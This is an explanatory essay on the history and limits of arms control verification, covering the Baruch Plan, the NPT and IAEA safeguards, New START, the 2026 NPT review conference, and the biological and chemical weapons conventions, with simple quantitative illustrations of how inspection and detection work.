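Acheson's committee estimated that early disclosures of American theory might save a capable country up to a year in a five-year project. The board assured Americans that their country would "at all times be in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed during the transition. Baruch offered every delegation copies of the report containing this assurance, so the Soviet negotiators could read it too.

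A little algebra shows how much trust each side needed. Let *G* be what a country gains if the agreement is completed, and *L* what it loses if the agreement collapses after it has made its concession, both compared with having no agreement. If *p* is the chance of completion, going first is worthwhile only when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the agreement's collapse would hurt a country three times as much as its success would help, the country must be more than 75% sure that the agreement will be completed. If collapse would hurt only a third as much as success would help, the country need only be more than 25% sure. Small, matched concessions reduce the loss from a collapse, and so reduce the trust required.

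In one such exchange, the United States would have paused bomb production while the surveyors did their work. Acheson's committee had left room for a pause, but Baruch's terms ruled one out. Even this trade would not have been perfectly balanced, because the United States could resume production but the Soviet Union could not make its uranium deposits secret again.

### Why the talks failed

Baruch's veto clause has received much of the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, because if the agreement broke down, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, whatever the voting rules. If so, Baruch made the plan harder to accept for little benefit. But the Soviet Union had good reason to want to keep the veto, since the ten-to-nothing vote shows how easily it could be outnumbered.

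But the plan would probably have failed even without the clause. The board's original version, which had no such clause, would also have sent foreign surveyors into the Soviet Union and put its uranium under international control while the United States still had bombs.

Stalin's wish for his own bomb is a stronger explanation for the Soviet refusal. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Gromyko had delivered the refusal himself and was speaking from distant memory, but his account fits what the Soviet government was doing at the time. He also said that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons, so Stalin's determination may have been partly a response to American policy.

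The United States was also reluctant, which OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, attributes to fear of Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman had lost interest by mid-1946 and that both governments kept negotiating largely for propaganda. Baruch and his associates preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades.

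Secrecy encouraged that expectation. Groves based his twenty-year forecast for a Soviet bomb partly on a secret Allied effort to buy up uranium. He claimed in December 1945 that the effort controlled 97% of world output, and few people knew enough to challenge him. A monopoly expected to last until the mid-1960s seemed worth keeping, but Truman might have traded some of it away if he had known it would end in 1949.

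Congress also tightened secrecy during the talks. The Atomic Energy Act, passed in July 1946, banned sharing industrial information with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Wu suggests the ban may have made foreigners doubt that the United States would ever give up its monopoly.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. That seems right, since Stalin's programme and America's refusal to disarm first could each have made the talks fail. Baruch's terms and Groves's secrecy probably mattered less, but they made it easier for both governments to refuse without testing whether the other was serious.

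### Lessons from the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the episode. The most encouraging is that a proposal that would normally seem naive can become official policy if a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics has just failed badly. In 1946 the United States formally proposed to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body, a step that would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier.

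Their other lessons are more sobering:

- People support international control for different reasons, and may change their minds.
- Support from "realists", who care most about national power, may be essential, but it can be tenuous and cynical.
- Secrecy gives power to those who control the information.
- Public opinion has a strong influence.
- Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents may call them politically naive.
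- Governments mostly muddle through instead of following a grand strategy.
- A workable scheme is hard to agree on.
- Trying to cooperate carries risks of its own.

Groves may be an example of tenuous or cynical support for international control. In January 1946 he told Congress that there must be either an enforceable world agreement or "exclusive supremacy" for America and its allies. In March he signed the letter from Acheson's committee that praised the board's plan as "a definitely hopeful approach". The letter also stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at any particular time, so Groves could endorse it without giving up anything he cared about. He may still have been sincere, since an enforceable agreement was one of his two alternatives.

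The evidence that support for international control was cynical depends mostly on guessing at motives. For example, James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy within his own department, and Stalin accepted the language of inspection within weeks of Skobel'tsyn's warning to Molotov, the foreign minister, that the Soviet position looked weak. It is easier to show that support was tenuous, even among idealists. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer, who had helped write the plan, had concluded that the Soviet Union could not be trusted. He went to see Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

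## Treaties, inspectors and counted limits

The talks on the Baruch Plan ended with mines, reactors and enrichment plants still under national control. Governments turned to the arrangement that the Acheson–Lilienthal board had rejected in 1946, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they keep the promise. They wrote it into a 1968 treaty for countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union took longer to accept limits on their own weapons, and did not let each other's inspectors count them until the late 1980s.

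### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 member states, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Five of them had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five may keep their weapons, but they have promised not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

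Under this bargain, inspectors check the promise not to build bombs, but nobody checks the promise to disarm, which has no deadline.

The right to peaceful use is also very broad. As long as inspectors can watch, a member may enrich uranium and extract plutonium, activities that the 1946 board wanted to reserve for an international authority. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, warns in the magazine Asterisk that a country can therefore meet all its obligations and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

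### How inspectors keep count

Each state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors compare each plant's records with the state's reports, then weigh, sample and count the material. Between visits, cameras record activity around the stores, and seals on containers reveal whether anyone has opened them. This works well at an ordinary power reactor, where the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid are much harder to check, because the material does not come in separate items that inspectors can count.

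Inspectors judge amounts of nuclear material against the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn each material into a bomb.

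| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* points out that a significant quantity is more than the minimum needed for a bomb, although people often describe it as the minimum. The figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth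 as large. That would reduce the significant quantity of plutonium to roughly 1 kg and make the inspectors' job much harder.

### What accounting cannot rule out

At a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, inspectors work out a balance:

unaccounted-for material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If every measurement were perfect, the answer would be zero unless someone had removed material, but real measurements have errors. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the uncertainty in the yearly balance is 1% of that, or 80 kg. A thief could take 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities, and the loss would look like an ordinary measurement error.

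The difficulty is worse than this suggests, because inspectors can't accuse a country every time its records show a small discrepancy. If we treat the 80 kg as one standard deviation and suppose that inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty, they would raise the alarm only when more than about 132 kg seemed to be missing. They would notice a real theft of 80 kg only about 26% of the time. For them to have a 95% chance of noticing, the theft would have to reach about 263 kg, or almost 33 significant quantities. Detecting the loss of a single significant quantity with the same confidence would take measurements about 33 times more accurate.

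Inspectors can do better by drawing up a balance every month. The plant then handles about 667 kg between balances, and a 1% uncertainty is less than 7 kg. But the operator has to stop and measure everything in the pipes and tanks each time, which is expensive. If the errors are independent from month to month, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty over the year is about 23 kg. But if a badly calibrated instrument is off by 1% in the same direction every month, the errors add up to 80 kg over the year.

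Plants can lose track of large amounts of plutonium even when nobody is stealing it. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described this problem in a 1990 paper that *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls seminal. At Sellafield in England, a broken pipe leaked a solution containing about 160 kg of plutonium for months before staff discovered the leak in April 2005.

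This is why the IAEA does not rely on accounting alone. Cameras and seals cover the routes by which plutonium could leave, so a thief would have to defeat them as well as hide the loss in the accounts. These measures apply only to plants that the inspectors know about.

### Iraq, and the sites nobody had declared

Iraq was an early member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations teams with much wider powers found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work took place at the same site as the reactors, in buildings IAEA inspectors had no right to enter. Iraq was enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that most experts thought obsolete.

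After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash programme to make one bomb from reactor fuel that the inspectors were checking. It hoped to finish before anyone could stop it, but the war interrupted the work. The inspectors knew exactly what fuel Iraq had, but their visits were too far apart.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their basic safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it declares much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with a day's notice or less and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium and plutonium.

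The protocol is voluntary. By 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive inspection agreements had a protocol in force, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of these 137 states remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

### North Korea's exit

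Inspectors did catch North Korea misreporting its plutonium. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount once, but the IAEA's chemical analysis suggested that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced its withdrawal again. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

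A member may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It can therefore build up nuclear expertise as a member and then leave. The inspections gave other governments about a decade's warning, but those governments could not agree on anything that stopped the programme. The 1946 board had also counted on warning and assumed that countries would act on it.

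### What inspectors can still see in Iran

In June 2025, the IAEA knew that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify this stockpile since that June. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) says no credible civilian purpose needs so much highly enriched uranium.

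The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. That day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began a bombing campaign that morning, which the United States later joined. More than a year later, the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think it is in a network of tunnels.

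Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones (IAEA 2025). In February 2026 the new war stopped inspections. Inspectors made one routine visit around the start of June, to the undamaged Bushehr power reactor (IAEA 2026), and returned there in September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so it is the least worrying major site in the country.

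Grossi told his board in June that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, meaning that its record of measurements, seals and camera images has a gap. If Iran let the inspectors in tomorrow, they would have to find and measure everything again. Some of the uranium might be under rubble, and they could not easily tell whether the bombing had buried missing uranium or someone had hidden it.

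On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. This was the first such referral in twenty years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The 2006 referral led to sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto any penalty, so the Arms Control Association expects no action (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In 1946 Baruch wanted to abolish the veto in such cases.

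Iran replies that the attacks caused the standoff. According to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it argues that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and would learn what inspectors found, and that nothing guarantees the information "would not be used for further attacks". The United States has also offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. Iran's fear is reasonable for a country at war with one of the board's members, though it does not explain why Iran made so much 60% uranium before the war. A state that expects inspections to guide bombers has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, and other governments may have noticed. The 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running, but it also caused the IAEA to lose track of where the uranium was.

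### Did the treaty slow the spread of the bomb?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record impressive by this standard.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because many forecasters of the time assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Robichaud attributes the small number of nuclear states mainly to governments weighing the advantages and drawbacks and deciding they didn't want the bomb. He describes the early treaty as "akin to a white picket fence". He says it became a serious obstacle only after India's test in 1974, when exporters began to restrict sales of sensitive equipment, and the superpowers pressed their allies to do without nuclear weapons in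 return for protection.

Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study that listed eight countries likely to acquire the bomb within ten years. What happened to those countries shows why the treaty's effect is hard to separate from the effect of alliances.

| Country | Built a bomb? | Joined the treaty | Formal American ally in the 1960s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | 1992, after testing | No |
| India | Yes | Never | No |
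| Israel | Yes | Never | No |
| South Africa | Yes | 1991, after dismantling its bombs | No |
| Australia | No | 1973 | Yes |
| West Germany | No | 1975 | Yes |
| Japan | No | 1976 | Yes |
| Sweden | No | 1970 | No |

None of the four countries that joined the treaty before building a bomb went on to build one. But three of them were under American protection, and all four may have joined because they had already decided against the bomb. Sweden, the only one without a formal alliance, had largely given up its weapons research before the treaty came into force.

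Taiwan's case suggests that pressure from an ally can matter more than a treaty commitment. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but secretly worked towards a bomb until 1988, when the United States, which it depended on for protection, made it shut down the key reactor. A government's interests also depend partly on what its neighbours are doing. Japan has less reason to want a bomb if it can be fairly sure that South Korea is not building one. Inspections help to provide that assurance, including to countries that have no alliance to rely on.

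The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably done little to stop governments determined to have the bomb, as Iraq and North Korea show. But the evidence suggests it has helped the much larger number of undecided or unwilling governments go without nuclear weapons, and has given their allies an early warning to act on. Nobody can reliably estimate how many nuclear states there would be without it.

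### From the Cuban crisis to the test ban

The NPT set no limits on the arsenals of the existing nuclear states beyond a vague promise to disarm. The Cuban missile crisis led to the first limits on the superpowers' own behaviour.

During the crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, while officers such as the captain of B-59 were making decisions in minutes. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand. The hotline reduces the risk that leaders misjudge each other, but only if they want to talk.

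In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. With the instruments of the time, neither side could always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted about seven visits a year to suspicious sites. Khrushchev would allow two or three. A ban on tests in the air needed no inspectors because each side could detect them from its own territory.

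When the crisis came, the three governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. As with atomic control in 1945, the shock moved an existing proposal to the top of the agenda. This time the governments reached an agreement, partly because neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. The arms race continued, and testing moved underground.

Two agreements followed in 1972, limiting missile defences and freezing the number of missile launchers. Each side checked the other by satellite and promised not to hide things from the other's satellites. Satellites can count missile silos but can't see how many warheads are on a missile, so inspectors have to check that in person.

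### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which came into force in 2011, let American and Russian inspectors do exactly that. It limited each country to:

- 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not deployed.

Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the true totals could be somewhat higher.

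Twice a year, the two countries exchanged lists of their forces, and they notified each other when missiles moved or left service. Every missile had its own identifying number. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to examine. The hosts then opened it so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed covered to protect design secrets.

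Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but random checks can deter a large violation. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. The chance of finding at least one of them in ten random checks would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

and after two years it would be 88%. If the country cheated on only 1% of its missiles, the chance in one year would be about 10%. This would matter little, because a few extra warheads change almost nothing between countries that have 1,550 each. An inspector in a country that has promised to have none is in a very different position, since a single hidden bomb may transform its neighbours' security. Verifying a limit is therefore easier than verifying a ban, and deep cuts would need better inspection than New START had.

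Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and the exchange of data ended, although Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Russia and the United States had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

President Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded two days after the treaty expired, Jeffrey Lewis describes a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a new treaty. He thinks such promises mean little without agreed definitions or inspections. For example, Moscow could choose whether to count its Oreshnik missile as long-range or intermediate-range. He also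 expects that American submarines may go to sea with more warheads without the Russians knowing.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, says that the United States and Russia have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. He also notes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that no nuclear states are negotiating any. According to Lewis, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, disputes such dating because an earlier set of limits lapsed before its successor was ratified. Lewis would still count the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which was in force at the time.

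### The third failed review conference

The NPT's members meet roughly every five years to review how well they are keeping it, and they adopt conclusions only if nobody objects. They failed to agree in 2015, when the United States objected to a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, and again in 2022, when Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks in New York, they failed to agree for the third review in a row.

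In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) trace the final breakdown to the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which the American delegation insisted on, according to diplomats they interviewed. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward. The American delegate said that Iran had held the members hostage.

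The five recognised nuclear states had already worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, including a call for a successor to New START. References to keeping human control over nuclear weapons also disappeared, leaving a request for "constructive dialogue". Chatham House thinks many countries will conclude that the five no longer care about their half of the bargain.

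The failure to agree in 2026 did not change anyone's legal obligations, and the treaty has survived earlier failures. Members agreed in 1985 because Washington and Moscow cooperated to protect the treaty, even though the arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had recently bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq. In 2026, the nuclear states cooperated mainly to weaken the text. The next conference is in 2031.

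### The Shenzhen declaration and the case for including China

Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The last of the four points in their joint statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), is about nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated an earlier statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

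Kimball calls the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient" in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The same three countries, with Britain and France, made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, and went further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. The five have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results on arms control. Kimball blames Trump for letting New START expire without trying to negotiate a replacement, and for turning down Putin's offer.

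The United States argues that a treaty with Russia alone is no longer enough. China is building up its forces quickly, and the United States accuses it of carrying out a secret nuclear test in 2020. If limits applied only to Washington and Moscow, the United States would have to deter two large nuclear rivals with a force sized for one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has therefore called for a new era of arms control that includes China. American diplomats add that all five recognised nuclear states promised in the NPT to pursue disarmament.

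China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. It had roughly 600 warheads in 2025, while the American military stockpile held about 3,700. Equal limits would either permit a huge Chinese build-up or require American cuts that no president has proposed, and unequal limits would keep China permanently in third place. At the review conference, its delegate, Sun Xiaobo, called the American proposal an attempt to shift responsibility onto others and said China had "no interest" in it.

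The American argument is a good reason to want China in a lasting agreement, but a weaker one for refusing to keep the old limits with Russia for one more year, since China could not have closed much of the gap in that time. Putin's offer also had a serious defect, because it included no inspections.

Kimball proposes that all five countries freeze their long-range missiles and bombers at current numbers while the United States and Russia return to talks on a successor to New START. Launchers are relatively easy to count from space, so a freeze could begin before the countries agreed on inspectors. But it would keep China far behind the United States and Russia, which China has refused to accept.

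## Biological and chemical weapons: one ban without inspectors, one with them

Satellites can count missile launchers, but they cannot show whether a vaccine factory or a pesticide plant also makes weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has no inspectors to check this and relies on each member's word. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, requires members to declare their weapons and relevant factories and to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

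### A ban that relies on each state's word

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using both kinds of weapon in war, but not making or storing them. In 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons, which his government thought had little military value. Three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the BWC for signature. Its members may not develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. They may keep dangerous organisms for medicine, defence and other peaceful purposes, so whether a freezer of samples is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal board had wanted to avoid such questions about purpose by having an international body own the uranium mines.

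The negotiators deliberately left out inspections. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, explains that the Soviet Union would not have accepted them. The United States may have seen little need to insist, because it assumed that the Soviet Union also had little to gain from cheating.

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block an investigation. In 2022 Russia complained about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. Since the 1980s, members have also promised to send each other yearly reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks. Nobody checks these reports, and many governments do not send them.

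### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. Within about two years of signing, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed drugs and vaccines for civilians but secretly worked on weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it came to employ about 30,000 people. The defence ministry also had its own laboratories. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the American biodefence programme was a cover for weapons work, and without inspections the Americans had no good way to show them otherwise.

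In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. When the United States asked about the outbreak, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated the story to audiences in the United States, and several eminent scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

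Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and worked out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and the wind had blown in that direction on a single day shortly before the first cases. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had kept hidden from the KGB showed that the victims had breathed the anthrax in. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time and was now president of Russia, said in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Russia also admitted that year that the weapons programme had continued long after the treaty banned it.

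Western governments had suspected a programme but learned its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts dodged questions and kept some rooms closed, but the visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme. UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

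So inspectors can find evidence of a biological programme, but these two cases were unusually favourable. A defector had told the visitors to Russia where to look, and Iraq had lost a war and had to admit inspectors with sweeping powers. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and its exchange of visits with the United States and Britain gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. The American government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme.

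### How a chemical inspection works

Negotiators began work on a complete ban on chemical weapons in 1980. Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections, which the Soviet Union accepted in 1987.

1. Every year, each member declares its plants that handle more than set amounts of the chemicals on three lists. The first list covers chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, the second covers those with some commercial uses, and the third covers those that industry makes in bulk. Members also declare many plants that make unlisted chemicals, because the equipment could often make listed ones.
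2. The OPCW chooses a plant, partly by risk and partly at random, and tells the government. It gives at least 48 hours' notice for a plant on the second list and five days' for one on the third.
3. The plant's managers brief the inspectors, who then tour the site. They compare the equipment with the declaration and check that the records of what came in match the records of what was used, made and shipped.
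4. The inspectors may take samples. To protect trade secrets, they can set their instruments to recognise only chemicals that matter to the treaty.
5. They write a report, and the government can comment on it before it becomes final.

The OPCW has recently carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection. If it chose plants at random, each would have about a 5% chance of a visit in any year and a 39% chance of at least one in ten years. Plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals get visits more often. That may be enough to deter the owner of a declared plant from cheating, but a government that wanted to cheat would sensibly use an undeclared one.

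The CWC therefore also allows challenge inspections. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it, so no country has a veto. The host can still limit what inspectors see by covering equipment or locking papers in a safe, and can keep them out of the site for up to four and a half days after they arrive in the country.

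| | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly declarations | Promised, but nobody checks them | Compulsory and open to inspection |
| Routine inspections | None | Military sites and chemical plants |
| Permanent staff | A support office with a handful of people | An inspectorate with several hundred |
| If a member suspects cheating | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council | Consultations or a challenge inspection |

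No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. One reason is that if inspectors found nothing, a guilty government would look innocent. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and could expect the accused to demand an inspection in return. The power to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but less so each year that nobody uses it.

### What the inspectors achieved and what they missed

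The CWC's greatest success has been destroying weapons. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants whenever the plants were running. The deadline was extended to 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023. With that, the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Nobody can give a verified total for biological weapons, because members of the BWC destroyed theirs, or said they had, without inspectors.

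In August 2013, a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the CWC and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW experts then found gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly without resolving them.

Attacks also continued. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017 and dropped chlorine several times, including in a 2018 attack on Douma that killed 43 people. Any chemical ban is limited in how well it can prevent chlorine attacks, because every country needs chlorine for industry and water treatment.

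Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Assad, and in 2017 it ended a joint UN–OPCW investigation into who was responsible for the attacks. The OPCW's members could act without Russia's consent, and they voted in 2018 to let the organisation name the perpetrators itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps produced a reliable record, but they didn't make Assad complete his declaration.

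That changed only after Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities have helped inspectors look for what he hid, and on 9 July 2026 the Executive Council agreed by consensus to restore Syria's rights, according to Eyon's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports. So the OPCW had pressed an unwilling government for more than a decade without discovering these bombs.

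Small poisonings are even harder to prevent. In 2018 someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with a Novichok nerve agent, and a local woman later died from it. Britain blamed Russia, which had certified the destruction of its whole declared stockpile the year before. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and members then added Novichok agents to the CWC's lists. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a similar poisoning in 2020. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Skripal attack and a different chemical believed to have killed Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Russia denies responsibility for the poisonings.

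As far as anyone knows, no state has used biological weapons in a war since the BWC came into force, while Syria repeatedly used chemical weapons as a member of the CWC. This difference doesn't show that bans work better without inspectors. Armies have less reason to use germs, which they find slow and unpredictable, and a secret biological attack may look like a natural outbreak. The world also knows more about Syria's violations because inspectors were there to document them.

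### Why chemistry got inspectors and biology did not

Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control depends partly on two features of a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, an agreement needs close inspection. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more unrelated secrets an inspector may learn. Together, the two features give four combinations.

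| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (long-range missiles since about 1970) | Agreement possible with limited inspection (warships) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with close inspection (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone", where agreement is very unlikely (cyber weapons) |

In the dead zone, a treaty needs inspections that would reveal too much for governments to allow. The same reasoning explains quite well why countries accept the IAEA's inspectors, who learn little about the rest of a country's economy by visiting a reactor.

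But the scheme does not by itself explain the difference between chemistry and biology. Vaynman and Volpe give both technologies the same ratings for the period since the 1950s. In both, military and civilian work is hard to tell apart, the weapons have only a narrow military role, and civilian uses are widespread. A technology with this mix of ratings could fall on either side of the bottom row, depending on whether military or commercial secrecy worries governments more.

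They settle the question by looking at what industry did. By the 1990s chemical companies had relatively few secrets that a visitor could steal, and they were used to government pollution and safety inspections. They helped the CWC's negotiators write confidentiality rules. Biotechnology companies were racing to make discoveries and fought inspections hard. This account is plausible, but much of it now depends on how the companies behaved and not on the two features.

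Regulation also separates the industries less than the argument implies, because drug factories are used to inspectors too. American drug regulators also inspect factories abroad. The companies presumably objected because they feared an international team might pass their research secrets to a competitor.

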